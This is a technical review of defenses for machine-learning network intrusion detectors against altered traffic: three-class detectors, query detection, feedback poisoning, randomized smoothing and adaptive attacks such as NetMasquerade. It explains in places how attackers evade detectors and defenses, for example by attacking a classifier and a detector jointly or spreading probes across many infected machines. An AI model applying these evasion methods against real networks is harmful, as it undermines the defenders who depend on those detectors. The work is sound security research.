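A defender can add a third class to the main model instead of adding a second model. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* describes detectors trained to classify flows as normal, attack or adversarial, where adversarial means an altered attack. An altered flow evades detection only if the model classifies it as normal, because the other two classes both raise an alarm.

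This training cut average attack success from 0.56 to 0.25. The change is reported as a 44.46% reduction, but 44.46% is roughly the share of attack success that remained, and the reduction was about 55%.

The study's recall figures are consistent with the starting value of 0.56. On average, the undefended models caught 87% of 230,879 unaltered attacks, and 67% of the total when the test set also included 205,224 altered ones. They must therefore have caught about 45% of the altered attacks and missed about 55%.

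The gain depended on the attack. Success rates fell to 0.05 for PGD and 0.03 for FGSM, but were still 0.44 for ZOO and 0.39 for a variant of C&W. An ensemble of three-class models, built from gradient-boosted decision trees, did much better, with an average success rate of 0.03. It stopped every attack except ZOO, which still succeeded at a rate of 0.27. The starting rate for this result is 0.41 in the abstract but 0.56 in the text.

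It is less clear what the ensemble learned to recognize. The researchers trained another model to identify which of the eight attack algorithms had produced an altered sample, and it was right 97% of the time. Each algorithm evidently leaves its own pattern in the feature vectors, and a three-class model can learn these patterns instead of general signs of evasion. All eight algorithms appeared in both training and testing, and all eight edited scaled feature values directly, whereas an intruder who pads real packets would leave different traces.

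The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Balanced accuracy, the average recall across the three classes, was 0.98, so the ensemble could have raised false alarms on anywhere from none to about 6% of normal flows.

### Attacking both models at once

All four detectors were tested on samples altered to fool only the main detector. An attacker who knows that a second detector is checking for altered samples can try to fool both. Carlini and Wagner showed how in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), where they bypassed ten detectors of altered images.

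Their standard attack searches for a small change *δ* that makes the classifier's score for the wrong class higher than its score for any other. To include a detector in the search, they merged it with the classifier into one model with an extra class, "altered". The merged model computes the score of the extra class as

(*d* + 1) × (the classifier's highest score)

where *d* is positive when the detector flags the input. Suppose the classifier gives a flow a score of 4 for benign and 1 for malicious. If *d* is 0.5, the extra class scores 6 and wins, so the merged model calls the flow altered. If *d* is −0.5, the extra class scores 2, and benign wins. The attacker then runs the standard attack on the merged model with benign as the target. Any solution passes both the classifier and the detector. For detectors that measure something else, such as how many similar training samples lie nearby,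 the attacker adds that measurement to the quantity the search tries to reduce.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors relied on are not intrinsic to altered images. The earlier attacks produced these properties only because nothing in the attacks' objective discouraged them.

Some of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner bypassed closely resemble the traffic detectors. They include Artifact, the benchmark that MANDA outperformed, and a small detector network attached to a classifier, which Debicha and colleagues describe as similar to TAD. Another was a classifier with an extra class for altered inputs. The three-class intrusion detector already combines classification and detection in this way, so an attacker with a copy of it could use the standard attack without merging two models first.

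None of the four studies of traffic detectors ran a joint attack, and joint attacks that work on images may not work on traffic. An intruder needs a realizable change that evades both models, and there may not be one. But the change can be much larger than in an image.

Like a second intrusion detector with its own features, an adversarial-example detector may make evasion harder without preventing it. Suppose the main detector classifies login sessions longer than 8 seconds as benign, and a neighbor comparison flags sessions of up to 20 seconds because most similar recorded sessions are attacks. An attacker who knows only about the main detector stretches the sessions to 9 seconds and gets caught, while one who knows about both stretches them to 25 seconds and evades detection. At three guesses per session and one session at a time, the longer sessions cut the attacker's speed from 20 guesses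 a minute to about 7.

### Recognizing repeated probes

The detectors above judge one flow at a time. An attacker who learns by trial and error sends a long series of flows, and the series may be easier to recognize than any flow in it. Query detection looks for such series by storing recent flows from each source and measuring how far each new flow is from the most similar stored ones. An attacker who adjusts a flow in small steps sends many similar flows, so the average distance drops below a threshold and the system blocks the source.

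Zhang and colleagues used this defense alongside their vote of three neural networks, and it provided most of the protection. It was well suited to the attacks they tested, which all improved a flow step by step using the detector's verdicts. No defense against repetition can catch a flow that the detector misclassifies on the first try.

Query detection works only if the attacker sends the probes to the protected network. An attacker can avoid this by training a surrogate model, or by buying the same commercial product and testing it in private. The attacker in the 2026 study by Debicha and colleagues never queried the target, yet the unprotected detectors' average detection rate was only 49% to 64%.

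The defense also assumes that similar probes come from a source the defender can identify. If the system needs ten similar flows from one address to reach a decision, an attacker can stay below that threshold by sending 1,000 probes through 200 infected machines, five from each. Comparing flows across all addresses would remove this weakness but would also bring in far more benign traffic that happens to be similar.

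A query detector can mistake benign traffic for probing, even when the traffic comes from a single address. Few people upload thousands of nearly identical pictures to an image classifier, but machines routinely send nearly identical flows. A temperature sensor that reports once a minute sends 1,440 a day, and backup programs and update checkers behave similarly. A defender could exempt known devices, but an attacker who controls one of them could then probe freely. Password guessing and scanning are also repetitive, so a query detector may flag them even when nobody is probing the intrusion detector.

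### Corrupting the prober's feedback

Adaptive Feature Poisoning, a defense from December 2025, corrupts the feedback an attacker gets from probing, so that the attacker draws wrong conclusions about which changes help evade detection.

An attacker without access to the detector's scores usually must infer its verdicts from the network's behavior, such as whether it blocks a connection. Suppose the network blocks login sessions of up to 8 seconds, and the attacker knows that 6 seconds fails and 30 seconds works. Trying 18 seconds, then 12, then 9 quickly brings the attacker close to the limit. If the network wrongly blocks the 12-second session, the attacker searches between 12 and 18 seconds instead and settles for a slower attack than necessary. If the network lets through a 7-second session that the detector has flagged, the attacker may launch the real attack with sessions that raise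 alarms.

Both kinds of false feedback have drawbacks. Blocking a session that should pass also blocks any employee whose login looks the same. Letting a flagged session through gives the attacker three more guesses, though the administrators can still receive the alarm. The defender therefore needs a good idea of who is probing before giving false feedback, which again requires telling probes from ordinary repetition.

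An attacker who suspects false feedback can repeat each probe. If the network gave a wrong response at random 30% of the time, the majority response to 11 identical probes would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Repetition does not help if the response is wrong in the same way every time, but the attacker can then rely on that response. If the network always lets 7-second sessions through, for example, the guesses sent in them reach the server, and the defender depends on someone acting on the alarms.

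The method assumes that the attacker relies on the live system's responses. It makes fewer assumptions than query detection about how the attacker probes, since even slow or scattered probes need feedback. But it does not protect against an attacker who prepares the altered traffic on a surrogate model and sends it once.

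## Guarantees from randomized smoothing

Researchers test adversarial training, ensembles and manipulation detectors by attacking them, so a good result shows only that the attacks they tried failed. Randomized smoothing guarantees that no attack can change the verdict on a flow as long as the flow's features stay within a certain distance, called the certified radius, of their original values.

### A vote among noisy copies

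Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier from any existing one. To classify a flow, the smoothed detector makes many copies of the flow's feature vector and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every feature in each copy. It then runs the copies through the original detector and returns the most common verdict.

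If nearly all the copies get the same verdict, a small alteration cannot overturn the majority, because the altered flow's noisy copies fall in almost the same region as the original's. The certified radius is

*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *p* is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning verdict, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹ is 0 for a share of one half and 1.83 for 0.966.

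The formula comes from the worst case. Among all detectors with a winning share of *p*, the one that loses votes fastest has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the alteration. When the alteration moves the flow a distance *d*, this detector's winning share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *d*/*σ*), which reaches one half when *d* equals *R*. A real detector may withstand larger alterations, but Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from *p* alone.

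The detector cannot try every possible noisy copy, so it has to estimate *p* from a sample. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses 20 copies to find the leading verdict and 200 new copies to estimate its share with 99.9% confidence. Even if all 200 copies of the password-guessing session are classified as malicious, the true share could be a little below 100%. If it were *q*, 200 unanimous copies would occur with probability *q*²⁰⁰, which falls to 0.1% at *q* = 0.001^(1/200) ≈ 0.966. With *σ* = 0.25, the radius is 0.25 × 1.826 ≈ 0.456.

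| Copies with the winning verdict | Lower bound *p* | Certified radius at *σ* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 of 200 | 0.966 | 0.456 |
| 180 of 200 | about 0.82 | about 0.23 |
| Fewer than about 123 of 200 | 0.5 or less | None; the detector abstains |

The sample has up to a 0.1% chance of overstating *p* for any one flow, so as many as 1,000 of a million certificates could be wrong.

No flow can get a radius above 0.456 with these settings. Taking more copies raises this ceiling slowly, to about 0.62 with 1,000 copies and 0.80 with 10,000. Doubling *σ* doubles the ceiling, but more noise makes the classes harder to tell apart. In Cohen and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% at *σ* = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

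### Why equal noise suits traffic badly

Adding equal noise to every feature, like using the uniform limit *ε* in adversarial training, comes from research on images. On traffic, the same amount can be far too strong for one feature and meaningless for another.

Rescaling every feature by its standard deviation solves only part of the problem. If the standard deviation of flow duration is 20 seconds, noise with *σ* = 0.25 has a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and about one in nine noisy copies of the six-second login session gets a negative duration. The same noise would barely change the duration of a long download.

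Noise makes even less sense for flags and categories. A TCP flag is either 0 or 1, and Gaussian noise turns it into values such as 0.7. If the detector rounds these back, noise with *σ* = 0.25 flips the flag in only about 2% of copies, so the vote reveals little about what would happen if an attacker flipped it. Flipping the flag moves the flow by a distance of 1, more than twice the largest radius in the example. Li argues that the certificates are conservative for flags because an attacker limited to a distance of 0.15 cannot flip one, but a real attacker who can set flags isn't limited to that distance.

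Li also numbers the categories and scales the numbers. With three protocols, neighboring codes are 0.5 apart, and with 66 services they are about 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.456 therefore covers a jump across 29 service codes but not a change from one protocol to the next, even though the order of the codes is arbitrary. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, derive a single certificate for inputs that mix discrete and continuous values, which could solve this problem. They developed it for models that combine several kinds of input, and nobody seems to have applied it to the flow records in these experiments.

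Noise on features that the attacker cannot change protects only against changes that no attacker can make, and it can split the vote and shrink the certified radius.

### Fitting the noise to each feature

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, learn a separate amount of noise for each feature. They draw ordinary Gaussian noise and multiply it by a weight *w*ᵢ for feature *i*. Training adjusts the weights in two stages:

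1. The relative sizes of the weights change so that noisy copies land near the detector's decision boundary. Copies that the detector misclassifies move back toward the correct side, and copies that it classifies correctly move toward the wrong side. An extra term in the objective keeps the weights from becoming too small.
2. A common scale factor starts at 0 and grows until the average certified radius stops rising. Too little noise gives a small radius because the radius is proportional to the noise, and too much splits the vote.

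The certified region is then an ellipsoid, with a radius of *w*ᵢ · Φ⁻¹(*p*) for each feature. Suppose training settles on noise of 4 seconds for duration and 10 bytes for mean forward packet size. With 200 unanimous copies, the certificate covers a change of 7.3 seconds or 18 bytes. It does not cover both at once, because the features share one budget:

(change in duration / 4)² + (change in size / 10)² ≤ 1.826² ≈ 3.33

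A change of 5 seconds and 15 bytes gives 3.81 and falls outside, although either change alone would fall inside.

Wang and colleagues tested BARS on Kitsune, on CADE, which looks for traffic from classes missing from its training data, and on ACID, which sorts malicious traffic into known classes. They report that BARS certified larger regions than existing methods did on all three. They measure the size of a region by averaging the radius over all features, and this average can rise because of features that don't matter for evasion. If the radius for a feature set by the victim's server grows from 0.2 to 0.6 while the radius for duration stays at 0.2, the average of the two doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, but the guarantee against stretching the session is no stronger. MARS, another smoothing method for intrusion detectors, reportedly increases the certified radius by 12.23%. That would raise the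 example radius of 0.456 to 0.512, and how much the gain helps would also depend on which features it came from.

For Kitsune, BARS certifies only traffic that the detector classifies as benign. Wang and colleagues skip samples classified as an unknown class because, they reason, these lie far from the boundary. But Kitsune learns only from benign traffic, so every attack it detects is classified as unknown and skipped. The certificates therefore guarantee only that small changes will not turn a benign verdict into an alarm. They do not cover evasion, which turns an alarm into a benign verdict. Han and colleagues moved nearly all of the botnet traffic that Kitsune detected across the boundary.

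For detectors with several classes, Wang and colleagues fit a different noise shape to each class. The guarantee assumes the same noise before and after the attacker alters the traffic, so an operator would have to choose the shape without relying on a classification that the attacker might change.

### Noise only on features the attacker controls

Li's detectors are two 8-billion-parameter language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B. A template writes each flow's features as text, and the model outputs a traffic class. Li adds noise only to features the attacker can set directly. These make up 14 of 25 features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 (a dataset of encrypted traffic) and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022 (traffic from connected devices).

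The main measure is certified accuracy, the share of all test flows that the smoothed detector both classifies correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. At a radius of 0.05, models trained only on unaltered flows reached 14% to 57% on the first two datasets. Li then trained them on two extra noisy copies of every flow, and they reached 68% to 100%.

The table shows how much of this depends on restricting the noise to controllable features. The middle column uses the same model as the first but adds noise to every feature during certification. The last column uses a separate model that Li trained with noise on every feature.

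| Dataset and model | Noise on controllable features | Noise on all features, same model | Noise on all features, model trained for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, LLaMA3 | 76% | 4% | 57% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, Qwen3 | 68% | 22% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021, LLaMA3 | 82% | 33% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021, Qwen3 | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022, LLaMA3 | 4% | 5% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022, Qwen3 | 10% | 9% | 60% |

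The largest advantage, 72 percentage points, comes from a comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the noise it was tested with. Against a model that was, the advantage is 4 to 19 points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and mostly disappears or reverses on the other datasets. Training on four noisy copies of each flow raised the traffic-aware method to 76% and 69% on RT-IoT2022, compared with the alternative's 58% and 52%, but lowered LLaMA3 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 76% to 61%.

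In another control, Li took the models trained with noise on all features and certified them with noise on only the controllable features or on randomly chosen sets of the same size. The random sets averaged 72% and the controllable features 70%. Li concludes that matching the noise in training and certification matters more than the choice of features. Noise on all features also gives a broader guarantee, since it covers changes to any feature, so the 99% for LLaMA3 on HIKARI-2021 is both higher and broader in coverage than the traffic-aware 82%.

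The narrower guarantee holds only if the other features stay fixed, but real alterations usually change them. None of the 14 controllable features in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 measures time, because Li classifies flow-level gap statistics as only indirectly controllable. An attacker who pauses between guesses changes those statistics, so the certificate no longer applies.

### Checking the certificates with transferred attacks

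Li also attacked the smoothed detectors by altering flows to evade an XGBoost surrogate, then passing them to the language models. The attack changed each controllable feature by up to 0.05 or 0.15. The smoothed detectors voted over 20 noisy copies of each flow. The table counts successes only among flows that the detector had classified correctly before the alteration.

| Dataset | Largest change per feature | Success without smoothing | Success with smoothing | Share that withstood the attack | Certified accuracy at the same number |
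|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.05 | 16.0% | 8.6% | 91.4% | 67.5% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.15 | 19.1% | 8.6% | 91.4% | 59.4% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.05 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.15 | 4.7% | 0.0% | 100% | 70.0% |

In every row, more flows withstood the attack than had a certificate. This is expected if the certificates are correct, but Li calls it a consistency check and not proof, partly because the last two columns have different denominators. Certified accuracy is a share of all test flows, including those that the detector gets wrong or abstains on. The certified figures for CSE-CIC-IDS2018 match Qwen3, whose smoothed version classified about 79% of all flows correctly. If 91.4% of those correctly classified flows withstood the attack, that is about 72% of all flows, which is about 5 points above the certified 67.5% instead of 24.

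The columns also measure distance differently. An attacker who changes each of 14 features by 0.05 moves the flow by up to 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.187 in a straight line, nearly four times the certified radius of 0.05. At a radius of 0.187, Qwen3's certified accuracy was 55%. Changing each feature by 0.15 moves the flow by up to 0.56. No certificate at this noise level could cover that larger attack, because the certified radius cannot exceed 0.456.

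The attack was also weak, succeeding on less than a fifth of flows even without smoothing. A correct guarantee has to hold against the strongest possible attack, and failed attacks like this one would be just as consistent with certified radii that are somewhat too large. Only a success inside a certified radius would be decisive, because it would expose either an error or one of the rare bad samples.

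### From a radius to seconds and bytes

An operator can't interpret a radius of 0.456 until it is converted back to the original units, and the conversion depends on how the features were scaled. If the defender divides each feature by its standard deviation, the guarantee covers a change of up to 0.456 standard deviations in one feature when the others stay fixed. The standard deviations below are assumed for illustration.

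| Feature | Value in the login session | Standard deviation | Largest certified change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6 seconds | 20 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Mean gap between forward packets | about 460 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 228 milliseconds |
| Mean forward packet size | 150 bytes | 200 bytes | 91 bytes |

The attacker cannot change these features one at a time. Stretching the session from 6 to 12 seconds moves the duration by 0.3 standard deviations, well within the radius, but it also doubles the mean gap, which moves that feature by 0.92. The combined move is √(0.3² + 0.92²) ≈ 0.97, more than twice the radius. The certificate covers a session of up to about 8.8 seconds, and counting the longest gap and the spread of the gaps would lower that limit. Even the tighter limits of Han and colleagues let the altered traffic take twice as long as the original, so a realistic slowdown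 can easily leave the certified region. Light padding may stay inside it, since adding 50 bytes to every forward packet moves the mean size by 0.25 standard deviations.

Leaving the region does not mean that the attack succeeds, only that the guarantee ends.

The same radius looks far larger if the defender instead scales each feature by its full range, and Li describes both kinds of scaling. If recorded durations run from 0 to 120 seconds, a radius of 0.456 corresponds to 55 seconds. Li puts a single packet at no more than 0.0001 on the scaled axis, so the radius would cover at least 4,560 extra packets. But noise with *σ* = 0.25 would then have a standard deviation of at least 2,500 packets, far more than the difference between a login session of 14 packets and a download of 500. A detector that votes unanimously under that much noise has probably learned to ignore the packet count, as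 if the defender had masked it.

### Inserted packets

The guarantee from Gaussian noise covers small changes to numbers, but an attacker can also add packets, which makes the distance measure unreliable for detectors that read a flow as a sequence of packets. If the packet sizes are 100, 200 and 150 bytes and the attacker inserts a 60-byte packet at the front, every original size shifts by one position, and the flow seems to have changed at every position.

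One solution is to delete packets at random instead of adding noise. Suppose each noisy copy keeps each packet with a probability of 10%. If the attacker inserts *k* packets, a copy loses all of them with probability 0.9^*k*, leaving an ordinary noisy copy of the original flow. A winning share of *p* therefore cannot fall below *p* × 0.9^*k*. With *p* = 0.966, this lower bound is still above one half after six insertions (0.513) but not after seven (0.462). A serious drawback is that a copy of the 26-packet login session would contain only two or three packets on average.

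*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies against attacks that combine insertion, padding and delays. It derives the certified region from noisy copies that include the kinds of change an attacker might make. In tests with three categories of combined attack, six traffic-analysis models and two datasets, Yan and colleagues report much stronger guarantees than existing methods gave, including ordinary smoothing, BARS and a deletion method. The datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23 according to the code release *USENIX Security'25 CertTA* (2025), differ from Li's, so the results do not show which method would certify more of the same traffic.

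If noise is added to the packets and the features are then recomputed, each noisy copy includes the side effects of changing the packets, which a feature-space certificate has to ignore or overstate. But a guarantee that covers added delays and packets does not automatically cover changes in the server's responses.

### Estimates that resemble guarantees

Some studies report CLEVER scores, which estimate the smallest change that would make a model misclassify an input. The original method samples the slope of the model's score at random points near the input, uses extreme value theory to estimate the steepest slope nearby, and divides the predicted class's lead by that slope. If the malicious score leads by 2 and the steepest estimated slope is 4 per unit of distance, the estimate is 0.5. The sampling can miss a steeper spot, so an attack may succeed at a smaller distance than estimated.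 A smoothing certificate also relies on sampling, but its probability of error has a stated limit.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list CLEVER under certified robustness metrics, though they acknowledge that their scores are not guarantees. Their formula also leaves out the classifier's slope. It averages the distances between 100 flows of one class, so it measures how spread out the class is, which does not determine how far its flows are from the decision boundary.

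Because the detector does not appear in the formula, every detector gets the same score on the same flows. In Raj and colleagues' tests, the smallest FGSM attack lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.1% to 95.5% and a random forest's from 99.98% to 26.8%, a difference that the scores could not reflect. Raj and colleagues cite scores below 1.5 for scans as evidence that every architecture is vulnerable to altered scans, but the accuracy figures are better evidence.

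### The cost in speed and clean accuracy

Smoothing slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic in Li's tests. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, LLaMA3's accuracy was about 84% without noise training or smoothing, and 82%, 81% and 78% at *σ* = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. But these figures count the leading verdict even where the vote was too close to certify. At *σ* = 0.25, LLaMA3 abstained on 8% of flows and Qwen3 on 14%. Treating abstentions as alarms produces more false alarms, while letting those flows through allows an attacker to evade detection by making the vote close.

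Certified accuracy on that dataset was lowest for benign traffic. At a radius of 0.05, LLaMA3 averaged 82% for the three malicious classes and 76% overall, which implies a little under 60% for normal flows. The same calculation gives about 50% for Qwen3. The remaining normal flows had a wrong verdict, no verdict or a certified radius below 0.05. Li does not report how many raised false alarms, and the sample included only 40 normal flows.

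Certifying a flow also takes hundreds of runs through the detector. Certifying 120 to 168 flows at three noise levels took one to two hours on a high-end graphics processor, or very roughly 10 seconds per flow at each level. Li considers this too slow for live traffic. Small neural networks can process the noisy copies in parallel. Wang and colleagues report that BARS took 99% less time on average than exact methods, which analyze the network for every possible change within the radius.

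The guarantee holds only for the majority vote over noisy copies of a flow. If an operator runs the original detector on live traffic and certifies selected flows later, the guarantee does not apply to the live verdicts.

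## Testing defenses against informed attackers and counting false alarms

Apart from randomized smoothing, the evidence for these defenses is a set of failed attacks, and an attack can fail because the researchers chose a weak one. A test that tells an operator what to expect needs four things:

- The attacker knows the defense and designs the attack against it.
- The attack makes only changes that real packets can carry, and the altered traffic still does its malicious job.
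- The researchers extract the features again from the altered packets, so the detector receives all the side effects.
- They report detection at a fixed false-positive rate, low enough for people to deal with the alarms.

A simulated attacker is stronger when it knows the defense and usually weaker when it can make only the changes that real packets allow. A test that ignores both factors can overestimate or underestimate how well the defense works.

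### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

Zaro attacked two undefended neural networks with several methods that differ in what the attacker can learn about the network. The table shows how many altered attacks each network still detected under the largest change allowed, about fivefold for a typical feature.

| Attack | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
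| Random changes | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| PGD on a surrogate model | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| PGD with full knowledge of the network | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Search that queries the network's score | 18.7% | 66.7% |

Tests using only random changes and a surrogate would have made the transformer look robust. Zaro considers a fivefold change a stress test, and the methods differed less at more realistic budgets. Surrogate attacks can also be stronger than this. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, PGD samples made against one surrogate evaded ensembles of ordinary detectors 98% of the time.

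An attacker can have full access to a model without using an attack designed to defeat its defense. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses published at leading machine-learning conferences, none of them for network traffic. Almost all of the designers had tried adaptive attacks, which are tailored to a specific defense. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen, using existing techniques and simpler attacks than the designers had used. In most cases, the defended model was no more accurate under attack than an undefended one.

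For each defense, the researchers read the paper and the code and wrote down why the defense might fail. They then chose a quantity for the attack to maximize and a method of maximizing it, and revised both after each failed attempt. They stress that nobody can automate this process, because no single attack would have worked against all thirteen defenses. They claim only that the original tests were too weak to support the ideas behind the defenses, not that those ideas are worthless.

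Several of their findings apply to the traffic defenses:

- **The attack has to maximize the right quantity.** Some of the original attacks would have failed even with a perfect search, because a higher score did not mean a better evasion. The adaptive test of MANDA has this problem, since the samples it produced were easier for the neighbor comparison to catch.
- **Complex defenses often depend on one or two parts.** Most of the protection in Zhang and colleagues' combined system came from blocking sources that sent many similar flows. A test of that system should therefore start with an attacker who sends few flows or uses many addresses.
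- **Some detectors of altered inputs fail when the attacker imitates a genuine input.** The attacker picks a real example of the desired class and alters the input until the network's internal activations match. Against a traffic detector, the example would be a recorded benign flow.
- **Adding adversarial training to another defense can make it worse.** Many of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, which is another reason to test the parts of an ensemble separately.

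### Which tests met the requirements

Altering packets can also defeat a defense in ways that editing feature vectors does not reveal. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) test their packet-altering attack, NetMasquerade, on detectors protected by BARS, the smoothing method that fits noise to each feature. The table compares their test with tests of the other main defenses.

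| Defense | Tested by | Did the attacker know the defense? | Did the attack alter packets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking features that are easy to change | elShehaby and Matrawy | Apparently not | Yes for padding, no for ZOO and C&W |
| Adversarial feature reduction | Han and colleagues | No; the same attack had selected the features | Yes |
| Adversarial training with constrained samples | elShehaby and Matrawy | Not stated | No |
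| Adversarial training with layer-wise regularization | Nasir and colleagues | Yes | No |
| PGD training of botnet detectors | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Yes, but within the distance used in training | No, but the features stayed consistent |
| Extra benign flows for graph detectors | Galli and colleagues | No | No; it added flows to the graph |
| Vote of three neural networks | Zhang and colleagues | Partly; it could query the vote | No |
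| Stacked classifiers with adversarial training | Soltani and colleagues | No | No |
| MANDA | Wang, Chen and colleagues | Partly | No |
| TAD | Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues | No; it knew only the main detector | No |
| Ensemble of three-class models | *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* | No | No |
| BARS | Liu and colleagues | Partly; it could observe what the detector blocked | Yes |
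| Smoothed language models | Li | No | No |

No row has a plain yes in both columns, because the informed attackers edited feature vectors rather than packets, and the attackers who altered packets knew little or nothing about the defense.

### Defenses that failed

Few studies report a traffic defense failing against an attack on the defended model itself. Three give figures for before and after.

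| Defense | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on artificial attack records (Piplai and colleagues) | FGSM | 91–92% of attacks detected | 4% detected |
| Adversarial training with layer-wise regularization (Nasir and colleagues) | PGD | 95% of all flows classified correctly | 33% classified correctly |
| Whisper, a detector designed to resist evasion (Liu and colleagues) | NetMasquerade | Average F1 of 0.96 | 1.2% of malicious flows detected |

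The top two rows come from feature-space attacks, which may have used changes that no packet could carry. These results show that the models were fragile, but an intruder might not have been able to do as much damage.

Alatwi and Morisset describe a fourth case without such figures. Abusnaina and colleagues built FlowMerge, an attack that combines a malicious flow with a flow from the class it should resemble, while trying to keep the result realistic. It succeeded every time against a convolutional network when the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Adversarial training made the network more robust against standard attacks such as PGD and C&W, but not against FlowMerge.

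BARS also failed against NetMasquerade. Liu and colleagues added BARS to Whisper and to a recurrent network and tested both on eight datasets. The attack's success rate stayed high, and on some datasets it was higher than without BARS. They suspect the random noise made the detectors less accurate. The certificates may still have been correct, because an inserted packet can move a flow's features far outside the certified region.

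MANDA now has an outside test as well. *NetDiffuser* (2026) tests MANDA and Artifact against altered traffic produced by a diffusion model, a type of network that learns to generate realistic data. Artifact assumes that altered samples lie away from natural data, and MANDA's neighbor comparison relies on a similar idea, so realistic generated traffic directly challenges both.

### Why one packet-level attack is not enough

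Liu and colleagues' simulated attacker knows nothing about the detector's model, features or training data. It sees only whether the network blocks its probes, and uses this to learn how to make malicious flows look more like benign ones. Liu and colleagues compared this attack, NetMasquerade, with four others on the same detectors. The table gives the share of malicious flows that escaped, averaged over twelve kinds of malicious traffic. It omits the Amoeba attack, which came closest to NetMasquerade against these detectors but works only if the receiving end reassembles the packets. It also omits the Kitsune detector, because the attack of Han and colleagues was built with Kitsune's features.

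| Detector | Random delays | Random delays and extra packets | Attack of Han and colleagues | NetMasquerade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 11% | 52% | 58% | 99% |
| FlowLens | 18% | 53% | 40% | 97% |
| NetBeacon | 19% | 39% | 48% | 98% |
| Recurrent network on packet sizes and gaps | 13% | 45% | 27% | 98% |
| Neural network on CICFlowMeter features | 22% | 50% | 34% | 96% |

The recurrent network looks fairly robust against the attack of Han and colleagues, which also alters real packets, but it missed nearly all malicious traffic altered by NetMasquerade. A test that uses only one attack can therefore overstate a detector's robustness, even if it alters real packets. NetMasquerade succeeded against Kitsune 91.8% of the time. The paper's text gives 99.1%, but only the lower figure fits the reported overall average of 96.65%.

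These rates count every undetected malicious flow, including any that the detector would have missed without the flow being altered. Including those flows makes little difference here, since most of the detectors had F1 scores above 0.9 on unaltered traffic.

NetMasquerade usually needed between 1,000 and 2,000 probes, and against NetBeacon it had reached about 36% of its final success rate after 200. A system that blocks a source after a few dozen similar flows could therefore stop most of the learning, provided that the probes come from one address. Liu and colleagues also gave the attacker false feedback at random. When 5% of the responses were wrong, the success rate fell by about 6 percentage points on average, and it declined only gradually even when 30% were wrong. Random errors alone therefore offer little protection, though a defender who chooses the false responses deliberately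 might do better.

The evidence that the altered traffic still worked is stronger for flooding than for scanning. Liu and colleagues measured the bandwidth of two flooding attacks before and after the changes and found almost no difference. For scanning, they only argue that the changes don't impair the attack.

They suggest three untested countermeasures: training on altered packets, certifying limits on packet changes, and adding randomness to the detector so that the attacker has no fixed boundary to learn. Randomized defenses have done poorly elsewhere. An attacker can average over many random draws, a standard technique that Tramèr and colleagues describe, so randomness may only force the attacker to send more probes.

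### Feature vectors that no traffic could produce

Most tests in the table of defenses edited feature vectors, so it matters how many of the edited vectors could come from real packets. Espindola, Santin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, using a small neural network trained on UNSW-NB15 that detected 4,788 of 4,937 denial-of-service flows. They attacked the detected flows with FGSM and PGD, changing only timing features, only volume features (such as packet sizes and byte totals), or both.

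They then checked eight relationships within each flow. For example, two features that both record the total bytes must agree, the mean packet length must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and a flow with no backward packets must have zeros in its backward statistics. All the original flows passed. The table shows the results at the largest limit, where each feature could change by up to a tenth of its range.

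| Features changed | Attack | Flows that evaded detection | Evasions that broke a relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | FGSM | 61.4% | 2.0% |
| Timing | PGD | 60.0% | 56.3% |
| Volume | FGSM | 72.4% | 98.7% |
| Volume | PGD | 81.3% | 99.97% |
| Both | FGSM | 60.8% | 98.5% |
| Both | PGD | 80.8% | 99.8% |

Almost every successful evasion that changed volume features produced recorded values that no real flow could have. The low figure for timing under FGSM is much less reassuring than it looks, because seven of the eight relationships concern only sizes and the eighth covers timing only in flows without replies. An attack could give a flow gaps between packets that add up to more than its duration and still pass every check.

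A high success rate is also a poor measure of how much the altered flows differ from real ones. PGD succeeded about 81% of the time whether it changed volume features alone or volume and timing features together, but changing both disturbed the correlations between features more than four times as much.

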